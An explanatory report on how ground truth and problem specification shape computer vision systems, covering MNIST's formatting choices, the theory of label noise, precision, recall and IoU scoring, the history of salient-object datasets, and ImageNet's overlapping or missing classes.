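# How ground truth and problem specification shape what computer vision systems learn

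## What ground truth is and how vision systems are trained and tested on it

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that deals with extracting information from images, such as which digit someone wrote on a form, whether a scan shows a tumour, or where the pedestrians are in a street scene. Most modern vision systems learn such tasks from examples. People collect images, attach the answers they want, and adjust a program until its answers agree with theirs. Researchers call these reference answers the *ground truth*. People create ground truth, though the name suggests something that already existed in the world. They decide what the question is, which images to ask it about and what counts as an answer, and a system trained on the result picks up those decisions too.

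To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. The simplest well-known case is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used as a test since 1994. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) stores each digit as 28 rows of 28 values, where 0 is white background and 255 is black ink, so one image is 784 numbers. (A colour photograph usually has three such grids, for red, green and blue.) Each image also has a *label*, a number from 0 to 9. Each of the ten possible labels is a *class*, and a person who supplies labels is an *annotator*. An image is labelled as a seven because someone recorded that label, since nothing in the 784 numbers marks them as a seven.

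Developers split their labelled images into three sets. They fit the program to the *training set* and use the *validation set* to choose between versions, for instance to decide how long to train. They hold back the *test set* until the end to estimate how the system will do on new images. MNIST comes with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and its users take a validation set from the 60,000. A *benchmark* is a public dataset with a scoring rule for comparing systems. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the rules as "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

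Testing a system on images kept out of training reveals whether it has only memorised its training images, but it can't detect a mistake that annotators made in the same way in both the training and test labels, because a system that copies the mistake is marked correct.

### Where the term comes from

Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, uses the Oxford English Dictionary to trace the phrase "ground truth" to an 1833 poem, where it means a fundamental truth. The technical sense seems to come from military reconnaissance. Woodhouse found a February 1964 report in the CIA's online archive with a footnote that explains the phrase as determining the actual state of the terrain in support of airborne sensors. By 1965, the phrase was also in print in civilian remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. There it meant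 checking aerial observations on the ground, for example by going to a field to see whether what looked like corn from the air was corn.

Hoffer (1971) reported in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* that the term "ground truth" had already "fallen into disfavor", partly because collection errors had made some of the data false. Hoffer preferred the term "surface observations".

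A NASA manual for mapping land cover in Mississippi shows the term "ground truth" entering machine learning. Joyce (1978), in *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information*, explains how field workers should record what grew on chosen plots, so that the plots could "train" a computer to "recognize" the same cover elsewhere in satellite data. Joyce still put both verbs in quotation marks. The planners had to define their categories before fieldwork began. In Joyce's example, a forest may count as pine if pines make up at least 75 percent of the crown area in the upper canopy. Lowering that threshold to 60 percent can produce a different map from the same satellite data.

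In machine learning, "ground truth" no longer implies observations made on the ground. Gil-Fournier and Parikka (2020), in *Ground truth to fake geographies*, describe how the term came to mean the expected outputs in a dataset, however people obtained them. These outputs can be a radiologist's opinion or the majority vote of crowd workers paid a few cents per image. Woodhouse, who counted some 27,000 articles outside remote sensing that use the term, wants it dropped and suggests that it means no more than what measurement theory calls an "accepted reference value". This report uses the term in that sense. The older, stronger sense persists even in the field where it originated. According to *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), analysts of satellite maps still typically treat their reference data as perfect, which it rarely is.

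Some authors prefer the verb form, "ground-truthing." *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay by the social scientist Florian Jaton in Issues in Science and Technology, uses it for the work of constructing and using these datasets. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, use it to cover defining the problem as well as deciding what the inputs and target outputs should be. The verb is useful because the noun alone makes it easy to forget that people do this work. Högberg and colleagues also argue that every ground truth is one of several that people could have built for the same task. That seems right, though some are less arbitrary than others, since annotators seldom disagree about, for example, whether a picture contains a car.

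### Five steps and four choices

Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, drew on fieldwork in an image-processing laboratory to describe the workflow behind detection systems:

1. The team collects a finite set of images.
2. People label the targets in them by hand, such as faces or cars.
3. The team pairs the images with their labels in a database, the ground truth.
4. Using one randomly chosen part of the database, the team designs the system.
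5. The team scores the system on the rest.

The team has defined the problem by step 4. In the laboratory that Jaton observed, researchers still studied the training set themselves and wrote formulas for the useful features. Neural networks, the many-layered programs that now dominate the field, learn features during training. This saves a great deal of labour at step 4 but doesn't change the decisions in steps 1 to 3.

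For comparing two systems, the choices their makers made are more useful than the order of steps in the workflow. Four choices make up a *problem specification*. The *image source* is where the pictures come from and which of them are kept. The *permitted outputs* are the forms an answer may take, such as one of ten digits or any number of rectangles. MNIST has no output for "this is not a digit", so a classifier trained on it will assign a digit to a picture of a shoe. The *labelling procedure* covers who supplies the labels, what instructions they get and what happens when they disagree. The *scoring rule* turns a comparison between outputs and labels into a number.

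Researchers can often change one of these while holding the others fixed, which lets them measure its effect. But they aren't fully independent. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of "fresh" impact craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if the archive held one image from before the impact and one from after. A week-old crater would be left out if no spacecraft had photographed the spot before the impact, so the image source determined the label regardless of what the crater looked like.

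### Why a classifier learns the labels, right or wrong

Training minimizes a number called the *loss*. For classifiers, this is usually *cross-entropy*. Given an image $x$, the classifier outputs a probability $p_k$ for each class $k$, and these probabilities add up to 1. If the recorded label is $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, which is close to zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and large when $p_y$ is near 0.

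Now suppose that the labelling procedure, applied over and over to images like $x$, returns class $k$ with probability $q_k$. The average loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k \;=\; H(q) + D(q\,\|\,p),$$

$$H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k, \qquad D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

$H(q)$, the entropy of the labels, doesn't depend on the classifier, so training can't change it. $D(q\,\|\,p)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when $p_k = q_k$ for every class. The loss is therefore lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the distribution of labels. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) uses the same split in a proof about noisy labels.

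The correct answer appears nowhere in this calculation. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, make the gap explicit. Let $c_i$ be the probability that $i$ is the correct class, and $T_{ij}$ the chance that the procedure records $j$ when the correct class is $i$. Then

$$q_j = \sum_i T_{ij}\, c_i,$$

and ordinary training aims at $q$, not at $c$. If 80 percent of annotators take a certain kind of husky for a wolf, the ideal classifier gives such pictures a probability of 0.8 for "wolf".

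Wrong labels often do less harm than one would think if only the classifier's top answer matters, unless most annotators make the same mistake. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three classes where the correct class is certain, but only 60% of the labels fall on it, with 30% and 10% on the other two. The top answer is still right, even though four labels in ten are wrong. In a second example, every label falls on the same wrong class, so the top answer is wrong too, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not correct it.

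Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on error. Suppose there are $K$ classes, and the labels give no usable information about the correct class for a share $\varepsilon$ of the images. In the worst case, any method that learns from those labels alone has an error rate at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\varepsilon$ higher than that of the best possible classifier. With ten classes and 5 percent of images, the gap is at least 4.5 percentage points.

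All of this assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match $q$. Real datasets often record only one label per image, and a large network can memorise these labels, assigning all its probability to the recorded one. Feng and colleagues tested whether knowing the annotators' error pattern would help by giving a standard correction method the exact $T$, which is never available in practice. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell until the method did no better than training without correction.

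### Scoring the answers

The common measure for classification is *top-1 accuracy*, the share of test images for which the class with the highest probability matches the label. It rests on the assumption that each image has one right answer.

A detector, which has to find objects rather than name a whole picture, needs two numbers. *Precision* is the share of its detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the reference objects that it finds. Jaton gives an example in which a system finds 30 targets, misses 18 and raises 12 false alarms:

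$$\text{precision} = \frac{30}{30+12} \approx 0.71, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{30}{30+18} = 0.625.$$

(Jaton's running text describes recall as the fraction of targets among the detected items, which is precision again. The worked figures follow the standard definition.)

Precision and recall both depend on the annotators as well as the detector. If 6 of the 12 false alarms were real objects that the annotators had overlooked, correcting the labels would raise precision to 36/42, or 0.86, and recall to 36/54, or 0.67, without any change to the detector.

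Detectors usually mark an object with a *bounding box*, a rectangle drawn around it, which almost never matches the annotator's box exactly. Agreement is usually measured by *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, which gives 0.67. If they are offset by 5 pixels, they share 50 of 150, which gives 0.33. A detection is commonly accepted if it scores at least 0.5, so the box that is 5 pixels off counts as two errors, a false alarm and a missed object.

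### A choice from the 1990s that still binds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) originally released the digits in MNIST as images of 128 by 128 pixels. LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 box and centred it in a 28 by 28 frame. Högberg and colleagues attribute the reduction to the limits of computers at the time, and point out that it has led to thousands of digit classifiers that accept only 28 by 28 images. Users have to shrink sharper modern scans to that size before these classifiers can process them.

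Researchers could train on the NIST originals, which still exist, instead of using this format. They presumably keep using it because scores on other images can't be compared directly with decades of published scores on images in this format.

MNIST contains accidental errors as well as the results of deliberate decisions. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the dataset's lost processing steps and found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Classifiers do substantially worse on the standard test set when trained on correctly centred digits than when trained on digits with the same error. Yadav and Bottou also found that the cleaner half of the test images comes second, not first as the dataset's documentation states.

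NIST intended digits written by Census Bureau employees for training and digits written by high-school students, which are harder to read, for testing. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups in MNIST so that results would not depend on which group was in the test set. This was sensible for comparing methods, but it meant that an MNIST score no longer measured how well a system reads digits from a kind of writer it wasn't trained on. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or roughly 13 errors in 10,000 digits. Those digits are all small and centred, and they come from the same two groups of writers.

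### Reference answers in newer kinds of model

A *supervised classifier*, the kind of model discussed so far, needs human-made labels for both training and testing. According to Jaton's essay, self-supervised learning, which underpins most generative AI, uses such labels only for testing.

Some vision models train on images from the web paired with the captions people posted alongside them, and learn to match each image with its own caption. The captions serve as labels, although nobody hired annotators to write them. They include only what people chose to write, so the caption "Sunday in the park" doesn't mention the dog in the photo. To measure how well such a model recognises dogs, researchers use conventional test sets such as ImageNet-1k, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

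*Multimodal language models*, which take images as well as text and answer in words, typically depend on reference answers at several stages. They learn to predict text that people wrote, and developers then tune them on example answers or on judgements about which of two answers is better. In one case cited by Högberg and colleagues, the judgements used to tune a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's text-only language model of 2020, came from 40 contractors. Its developers described these contractors as "clearly not representative" of the people who would use it. Testing a multimodal model on labelled images also requires someone to decide which answers match the label, which was never necessary with a supervised classifier. If the label is "golden retriever", for example, they must decide whether to accept the answer "a dog".

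## How the definition of a salient object was made and remade

People often disagree about which part of a photograph is *salient*, meaning that it draws the eye. Researchers who wanted computers to find the salient part first had to decide what counts as finding it, and they have changed their criterion several times.

The idea of salience comes from the study of human vision. Psychologists and neurobiologists distinguished two ways the brain selects from more visual data than it can process. A fast process picks out conspicuous things, such as colour contrasts, regardless of the task, and a slower one searches for whatever the current task requires. In 1985 Koch and Ullman called the result of the fast process a "saliency map". Computer scientists, whose cameras also produced more data than their machines could handle, wrote programs to imitate the fast process. These programs compared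 each part of an image with its surroundings to predict the few places where a viewer would look first, which could help crop pictures automatically or fit them onto small screens.

Nobody had a good way to score such programs on ordinary photographs. Itti, Koch and Niebur acknowledged in 1998, in a passage Jaton quotes, that "no objective reference is available for comparison" and that observers may disagree about which places are most salient. According to Jaton, the lack of reference answers kept saliency detection a minor topic for almost another decade.

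### One object in every picture

In *Learning to Detect A Salient Object*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2007) avoided the problem by redefining the task as finding the one object that attracts the most attention and treating everything else as background. They had noticed that older programs often marked the wrong things. In a photograph of a leaf in front of a grid, for example, Itti's program picked out the high-contrast lines of the grid and gave the leaf a low value.

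They gathered 130,099 photographs, mostly from image forums and search engines, and picked out by hand more than 60,000 that contained a salient object or a distinctive foreground object. From these they chose 20,840 for labelling. They sensibly left out pictures with a very large object, because a program can score well on these by marking the whole picture. If the object covers 80 percent of the picture, this gives 80 percent precision and 100 percent recall.

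Three annotators then drew a rectangle around the most salient object in each of the 20,840 pictures, which took about three weeks. Let $a_x^m$ be 1 if annotator $m$ put pixel $x$ inside the rectangle and 0 otherwise. With $M$ annotators, the reference answer for that pixel is the share who included it:

$$g_x = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_x^m.$$

To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues calculated how much of the total lies on pixels above some threshold $t$:

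$$C_t = \frac{\sum_{x:\,g_x>t} g_x}{\sum_x g_x}.$$

With three annotators, only a pixel that all three included has a value above 0.9. So $C_{0.9}$ is the area common to all three rectangles, divided by the average area of a rectangle. All three annotators were highly consistent on 63 percent of the pictures, and at least two of them were consistent on 92 percent. (Jaton gives the size of this first set as about 13,000 images, which is roughly how many the three annotators agreed on. The set that Liu and colleagues call "image set A" contains all 20,840.)

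Finally, they drew 5,000 pictures at random from those where $C_{0.9}$ was above 0.8, and nine other people labelled them. The labels were less ambiguous than in the first round, as expected after such a selection. The pictures that failed the agreement test included some with several separate objects and some where a part of an object was interesting in its own right. Such pictures may have no single "most salient object", and the 5,000 contain few of them by design. Liu and colleagues wrote that they were concentrating on the single-object case and planned to move on to shapes other than rectangles, to several objects and to pictures with no salient object at all.

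They used 3,000 of the pictures to train a program that combined three measurements: local contrast, the difference in colour between a rectangle and its surroundings, and how widely each colour is spread over the picture. The third measurement gave less weight to pixels near the border, which suits photographs with the subject in the middle, where most photographers put it. This habit also distorts the scores of programs that predict where people look. According to *Salient Object Detection* (2014), a survey of the field, a blurred blob at the centre of the image often outscores many of them.

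The new program beat both its rivals on the full set of labelled pictures outside the training set. Its error on the F-measure, a weighted average of precision and recall, was 42 percent lower than one rival's and 34 percent lower than that of Itti's program. But Itti's program was designed to predict points where the eye would land, not to draw boxes around objects. To get a rectangle from it, Liu and colleagues drew a box around 95 percent of those points, then scored the box on how well it fitted an object.

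### Outlines instead of rectangles

A rectangle around a bird with spread wings contains a good deal of sky. Suppose the bird fills 60 percent of the rectangle. If the rectangle is the ground truth, a program that marks all of it scores 1 on both precision and recall. A program that traces the bird exactly has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.6, so it scores worse even though its answer is better.

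Wang and Li (2008), in *A two-stage approach to saliency detection in images*, dealt with this by relabelling 300 of the 5,000 pictures. They outlined each salient object by hand with the help of a segmentation tool. The program that traces the bird scores 1 for both precision and recall against the outline, while the precision of the one that fills the rectangle drops to 0.6.

They kept the rest of the definition. A pixel still either belonged to the salient object or didn't, and the pictures were still ones Liu and colleagues had chosen. Other researchers later published datasets with two objects, or with objects away from the centre. But according to Jaton, nobody had seriously challenged the 2007 framing by late 2013, and new programs competed mainly on speed and accuracy.

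### Several objects, faces and degrees of importance

In November 2013 Jaton began sitting in on the meetings of three young researchers at a European technical institute who did want to challenge it. They had three complaints. First, existing programs could find only one or two objects in simple pictures, while the photographs people take are cluttered. Second, the programs ignored faces, though faces attract attention at once. Third, the programs gave yes-or-no answers, when one face in a picture may matter more than another, and both more than a chair. The group couldn't fix any of this by writing a better program for the existing data. No dataset contained the answers they wanted a program to give, so they needed a new ground truth.

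The group collected 800 high-resolution pictures, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and made sure that 632 of them contained faces. Choosing the pictures raised questions they hadn't foreseen. One picture showed basketball players, and one of the researchers recognised some of them. He pointed out that viewers might mark a face because they know it. A colleague agreed that fame probably makes a face more important but said they wanted to keep that out of their method, so they avoided pictures like it. Fame does affect where people look, but the group had decided that their problem was about something else.

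The group got its labels through crowdsourcing, which had become cheap since 2007. They paid about $950 for 30 workers to draw rectangles around whatever they found salient. The group would have preferred outlines but expected the workers to draw them either sloppily or slowly and at high expense. One researcher also argued that many opinions were needed only to choose what was salient, which he called "a really fuzzy decision", and not to outline it, since hardly anyone disputes where a tree ends.

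By February 2014 they had tens of thousands of rectangles, and they turned these into reference answers in four steps:

1. They laid all the rectangles for a picture on top of one another, which gave a map of how many workers had marked each spot.
2. They applied Otsu's method, a standard formula for picking a cut-off that splits values into a high and a low group, and kept the regions above it.
3. They outlined the objects and faces inside those regions by hand, which took a full week.
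4. They gave each outlined item the average value of its region, so that a face most workers had marked ended up with a higher number than a ball only some of them had marked.

The group used 250 of the pictures to develop a program and kept the rest for testing. On the test pictures, the program did significantly better than the published ones they compared it with. They submitted the results to an important European conference.

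### A rejection and a prize

The conference rejected the paper in June 2014. The three reviewers found it technically sound. They had doubts about the value of adding faces, but they all objected to the testing. One wrote, "The experiments are tested only on the ground truth created by the authors." They argued that if the program was better than the older ones, the group should show that on the older datasets too.

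The group could have quickly tested its program on the older datasets, since they were online and the test scripts were nearly the same. One of the researchers told Jaton that most of these datasets had no more than ten pictures with faces, and their typical picture had a car or a bird in the middle, so testing on them would not show how well the new program did what it was designed for. According to Jaton, the main reason was that the older programs would have outperformed the new one.

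A year later the group submitted the same ground truth and program to a smaller conference. This time they presented the ground truth as the contribution and the program as one example of what people could do with it. The paper won the prize for best short paper.

It's easy to sympathise with the group, because Liu and colleagues had also tested their program only on pictures they had collected and labelled themselves, against rivals built for another purpose, and theirs became the founding paper of the field. But in 2007 there was no other dataset to test on. By 2014 there were several, and the reviewers had good reasons to ask for results on them. A team that creates both the test and one of the programs being tested has a large advantage, even if everyone is honest. Even a poor result on the older pictures would have been useful, because someone choosing a program for a mixed photo collection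 needs to know how much accuracy on birds they give up for better results on faces. One reviewer also asked for separate results on pictures with and without faces. The group could have started on that with their own data, which included 168 pictures without faces.

### Clutter, and pictures with nothing to find

Other researchers made similar complaints about the datasets. *What is a salient object?* (2014) lists 19 datasets, calls for the field to stop relying on simple, biased ones, and uses viewers' eye movements to measure how salient an object is. *Salient Objects in Clutter* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) argues that the collectors of almost every dataset had assumed that a picture contains at least one salient object and had thrown out pictures without one.

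Their own dataset, SOC, has 6,000 images. Half have no salient object and show things such as textures, skies, crowds and shop interiors. The other half come from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Five viewers drew boxes around what they found salient, and Fan and colleagues kept a picture only if a majority had boxed the same object, with an intersection over union above 0.8. SOC was meant to correct the older datasets, but it uses the same kind of agreement filter as in 2007, so it still leaves out pictures on which viewers disagree.

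The best programs had F-measures above 0.9 on most of the older datasets but below 0.45 on SOC. Much of that drop comes from the scoring rule. When the reference answer contains no object, there is nothing to detect correctly, and Fan and colleagues say the F-measure is then 0 whatever the program does. By that account, a perfect program would average only about 0.5 on a dataset where half the pictures are empty.

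The S-measure, which compares the structure of the predicted and reference regions, doesn't have this defect. The 16 neural networks in the 2018 paper scored between 0.607 and 0.748 on it for pictures with a salient object. *Salient Objects in Clutter* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of that paper, reports that a newer network, SCRN, scored above 0.9 on an older dataset. For SOC, its introduction gives SCRN's score as below 0.8, while its results table gives 0.833. Performance was therefore worse on SOC, but by much less than a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 suggests.

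Mismatched definitions may not explain all of that loss. When Fan and colleagues retrained nine leading networks on SOC's own pictures with salient objects, the networks' average scores on such pictures were still only about 0.74 to 0.79. Either cluttered scenes are harder, or 1,800 training pictures are too few.

Researchers have since taken up the group's third complaint as well, and now treat ranking salient objects by importance and counting them as separate tasks. Few datasets still include images without salient objects. Of the 17 datasets that Fan and colleagues list, only SOC and one other include such images, and the other consists mostly of plain textures.

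### Do we get the algorithms of our ground truths?

Jaton concludes from the group's story that "to a certain extent we get the algorithms of our ground truths". On a modest reading, this means that the reference answers limit what a system learns, and that it will do best on answers like the ones it was built from. But Jaton also makes the much stronger claim that two systems built on ground truths with different targets are "irreducibly different and not commensurable", so a researcher can't call one better than the other.

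An experiment in the 2021 paper is relevant to both. Fan and colleagues trained a single network, UC-Net, separately on 800 pictures from each of seven datasets, then tested every version on 200 pictures from each dataset. The table gives the S-measures.

| Test pictures from | Trained on the same dataset | Best of the six other versions | Worst of the six other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.791 |
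| MSRA10K | 0.921 | 0.898 | 0.768 |
| DUT-OMRON | 0.854 | 0.800 | 0.686 |
| DUTS | 0.910 | 0.904 | 0.834 |
| ECSSD | 0.901 | 0.890 | 0.749 |
| HKU-IS | 0.910 | 0.903 | 0.774 |
| ILSO | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.841 |

The version trained on the same dataset scored highest in all seven tests, as expected under the modest reading. The network was the same throughout, so its design can't explain the result. But the margin over the next best version was often tiny, at 0.006 on DUTS and 0.007 on HKU-IS. Although different people made these datasets, using several of them seems to train the network to do nearly the same thing.

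The version trained on SOC came last on all six of the other datasets, although SOC's makers present it as the dataset closest to real scenes. A more realistic ground truth evidently doesn't always produce a system that works better everywhere.

Even the modest reading needs a qualification, because systems that learn from the same ground truth can still turn out rather different if their designs differ. In the 2018 tests, the networks MC and IMC had both learned from MSRA10K, where most pictures contain a single salient object. On pictures where the object fills more than half the frame, MC scored 20.8 percent below its average and IMC scored 3.2 percent above. Fan and colleagues attribute IMC's success to how it combines a coarse map of the whole scene with finer segments.

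The strong claim is much less convincing. The table compares versions of UC-Net trained on different ground truths without any difficulty. *Salient Object Detection* (Borji, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) had already tested 41 models, including ten built to predict where people look, on seven datasets. The models designed to find salient objects generally did better at that task. This result supports the modest reading, and finding it required the kind of comparison that the strong claim rules out.

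Newer evidence on how different such systems are comes from *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025), which studied the older task of predicting where people look. Performance fell by around 40 percent when a model trained on one dataset was applied to another, and training on more varied data didn't close the gap. Kümmerer and colleagues then built a model in which fewer than 20 numbers depend on the dataset, such as how strongly viewers favour the centre and how widely their gaze spreads. Adjusting only those numbers accounted for more than three quarters of the gap, and as few as 50 examples were enough for much of the improvement. Gaze points are not salient objects, so the result may not carry over in full, but it counts against describing such systems as "irreducibly different".

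Part of the strong claim is worth keeping. On SOC's pictures, the version of UC-Net trained on SOC beats the one trained on MSRA10K by 0.884 to 0.800. On MSRA10K's pictures, it loses by 0.768 to 0.921. Which version is better therefore depends on the user's pictures. A shop cutting products out of catalogue photographs would probably do better with the one trained on MSRA10K. Jaton is right that there's no overall winner, but this is a reason to publish scores on both datasets, which is more or less what the reviewers wanted.

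### Constructed and arbitrary

The saliency researchers clearly made their ground truths. Högberg and colleagues think every ground truth is made, even one that looks like simple measurement. In one of their examples, a project to classify the surface of Mars, a classifier reached 74 percent accuracy with 14 types of terrain. The investigators then sorted the same pixels into five broader types, and a newly trained classifier reached 92 percent. Högberg and colleagues say that which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. People planning where to land a rover would have to decide which differences in terrain matter and how much accuracy they need.

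Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, explains why somebody always has to choose. He draws on the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 argument that a learning program with no built-in preferences could only look up the examples it had stored, because it would have no basis for deciding how to treat a new one. Ground truths provide part of the outside guidance that a program needs. Jaton calls them necessary but contingent, meaning that a program needs some such reference but could have had a different one.

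Högberg and colleagues answer four objections. The first is that datasets are simply the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that making a dataset involves decisions, and different decisions would have produced a different dataset. This is true, but the alternatives are not necessarily equally good. Wang and Li's outlines and the earlier rectangles are both constructions, but the outlines are better for anyone who cares about the object's shape.

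The second objection is that experts, or large enough crowds, can act as neutral instruments that record what is there. Högberg and colleagues point out that medical experts disagree with one another, and even with their own earlier judgements. This means no single expert can be treated as infallible, but there may still be a fact for them to be right or wrong about, since two thermometers can also disagree. The reply works much better for saliency, where the viewers' reactions are what is being measured and a disagreement between them may not be an error.

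The third objection is that more data, or more kinds of data, would solve the problem. Högberg and colleagues mostly just assert that nothing can remove the contingency, but the saliency case supports this claim. A program trained on a hundred million more photographs with one object each would still not learn what to do with a photograph that has none. The last objection is that documenting all these choices is too much work, and they answer that the work is necessary for people to use the results properly.

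Högberg and colleagues also describe ground-truthing as "creative, interpretative, contingent, and therefore subjective". The "therefore" is too strong, because a contingent choice, one that people could have made differently, is arbitrary only if they had no good reason for it. Elsewhere they write, more carefully, that ground-truthing is arbitrary "to some degree", which fits the history of saliency better. Annotators have little choice about where the tree ends. The group didn't have to leave out famous faces, but they could explain why they did.

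We can also infer little about how much a choice matters from how arbitrary it is. The 80 percent agreement threshold of 2007 was arbitrary, since 75 or 85 percent would presumably have worked just as well. Researchers had a good reason to restrict the task to one object per picture, because nobody had yet found another way to get usable answers for ordinary photographs. Yet this restriction left programs with no way to indicate that a picture contained no salient object.

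## Choosing the list of categories

A classifier can output only the classes on its list, so whoever writes the list decides what the classifier can tell apart. The classes in ImageNet, the photo collection behind ImageNet-1k, are nouns from WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton University in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning, such as "auto" and "car", into *synsets*. It gives each synset a short definition and arranges the synsets from general to specific, so that "chair" comes under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". The ImageNet team gathered pictures for each class from the web and paid crowd workers to confirm that the pictures showed that class. The organisers of a 2012 competition then chose 1,000 of the classes, which became ImageNet-1k.

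Anyone who trains and scores a single-label classifier on such a list assumes three things about the list. Let $m_k$ be 1 if the object in a picture belongs to class $k$, and 0 otherwise.

- The classes *exclude* one another: no object belongs to two of them, so $\sum_k m_k \le 1$.
- The list *covers* the pictures: every object belongs to at least one class, so $\sum_k m_k \ge 1$.
- Membership is *visible*: the picture alone settles the value of every $m_k$. This fails if members of two different classes can look exactly alike.

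ImageNet-1k breaks all three in places.

### Classes that overlap

Some classes in ImageNet-1k overlap or contain others, although the dataset's creators said that none did. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) grouped the classes on which a strong classifier made many errors, reviewed the groups by hand, and identified 151 problematic classes. Some classes contain others, as "tub" contains "bathtub". Some cover parts of objects that have their own class, as "space bar" does with "computer keyboard". Others are the same thing under two names. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a convex lens for starting fires, but the pictures in that class show ordinary sunglasses, which already had their own class.

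Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, which was trained on captioned web pictures and classifies an image by picking the class name that fits it best. It scored 73 percent on the problematic classes and 87 percent on the rest. The whole gap can't be attributed to overlap, because they had started from classes with high error rates, and some of those may be hard for other reasons.

In other classes the name doesn't match the pictures. WordNet has two synsets called "tiger cat", one for a domestic cat with a striped coat and one for a wildcat of Central and South America. ImageNet-1k uses the first, but its "tiger cat" pictures include wildcats and tigers. ImageNet-1k also has a class for tabby cats, whose definition overlaps with that of the striped domestic cat. OpenCLIP classified 57 percent of the "tiger cat" training pictures as tabbies, 24 percent as tigers and only 7 percent as tiger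 cats. Since it correctly classified 99 percent of the pictures in the tiger class, most of the 24 percent probably are tigers.

A class can change its meaning between training and testing. In ImageNet-1k, the training pictures for "canoe" show mostly canoes, along with many kayaks and other boats. The validation pictures, which the organisers collected up to three years later, show only kayaks. The dataset has no kayak class, so "canoe" counts as the correct answer. When Kisel and colleagues changed the class name they gave OpenCLIP from "canoe" to "kayak", its accuracy on the class rose from 48 to 100 percent.

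The crowd workers had little chance to notice any of this, because they checked pictures against one class at a time. Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of validation pictures that are identical in every pixel but have different labels. A classifier that gives identical pictures the same answer must get at least one picture in each pair wrong.

Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, criticize the use of dictionary definitions, which are based on what words mean and often don't tell an annotator what to look for. ImageNet's "dulcimer" class, for instance, mixes two kinds of instrument. They propose that annotators first mark each object, then sort the objects by visible traits, such as the number of strings, and finally name them. This should reduce confusion between instruments in photographs clear enough to count the strings.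 It doesn't help when the difference people care about isn't visible.

### Laptop or notebook

ImageNet-1k has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", although the two words are now interchangeable. WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". Some people used to reserve "notebook" for the slimmer, less powerful machines.

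Suppose that a portable computer in picture $x$ has the label "notebook" with probability $\eta(x)$, and otherwise "laptop". The best a classifier can do is give the likelier word, so its highest possible accuracy on these pictures is the average

$$A^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x))\big].$$

If the two classes are equally large and their pictures look alike, $\eta(x)$ is always 0.5 and no classifier can beat a coin toss on average. $A^*$ can exceed 0.5 only if the pictures differ in some way, for example if websites used "notebook" more often for silver machines. A classifier could score better by learning this captioning habit, but it wouldn't be any better at recognising computers.

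OpenCLIP's results on the training pictures look much like this. The table gives its answers in percent.

| Recorded label | Answered "laptop" | Answered "notebook" | Answered another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 35.8 | 44.6 | 19.6 |
| Notebook | 17.2 | 65.8 | 17.0 |

With both classes weighted equally, OpenCLIP matched the recorded label in about 62 percent of the cases where it chose one of the two words. The wording of a class name alone can change the result substantially. OpenCLIP got 16 percent of the notebooks right with WordNet's full name for the class, "notebook, notebook computer", and 66 percent with "notebook computer".

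Kisel and colleagues see two solutions, merging the classes or no longer counting a swap between them as an error. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) chose the second for ReImageNet, their re-annotation of the validation set, and also revised many class definitions. Accepting swaps is probably better for a benchmark because it keeps the list of 1,000 classes intact, so existing classifiers can still run on the benchmark.

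### When no class fits

A classifier trained on MNIST has to call a shoe a digit, and the reason lies in how classifiers usually produce their probabilities. The network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores with the *softmax* function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so some class always has the highest probability. They depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. With three classes, raw scores of 10, 6 and 6 give the first class a probability of 0.96, and so do scores of 1, −3 and −3. Even if low scores for every class were a sign that nothing on the list fitted the picture, the probabilities would not show it.

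ImageNet-1k has no class for some animals, such as the domestic ferret. Kisel and colleagues had an expert check the validation pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", a different species. Only 2 percent of them, a single picture, showed a black-footed ferret, and 80 percent showed domestic ferrets. A classifier is scored as correct on the domestic ferret pictures only if it names the wrong species. Across the validation set, Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8 percent of the images contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

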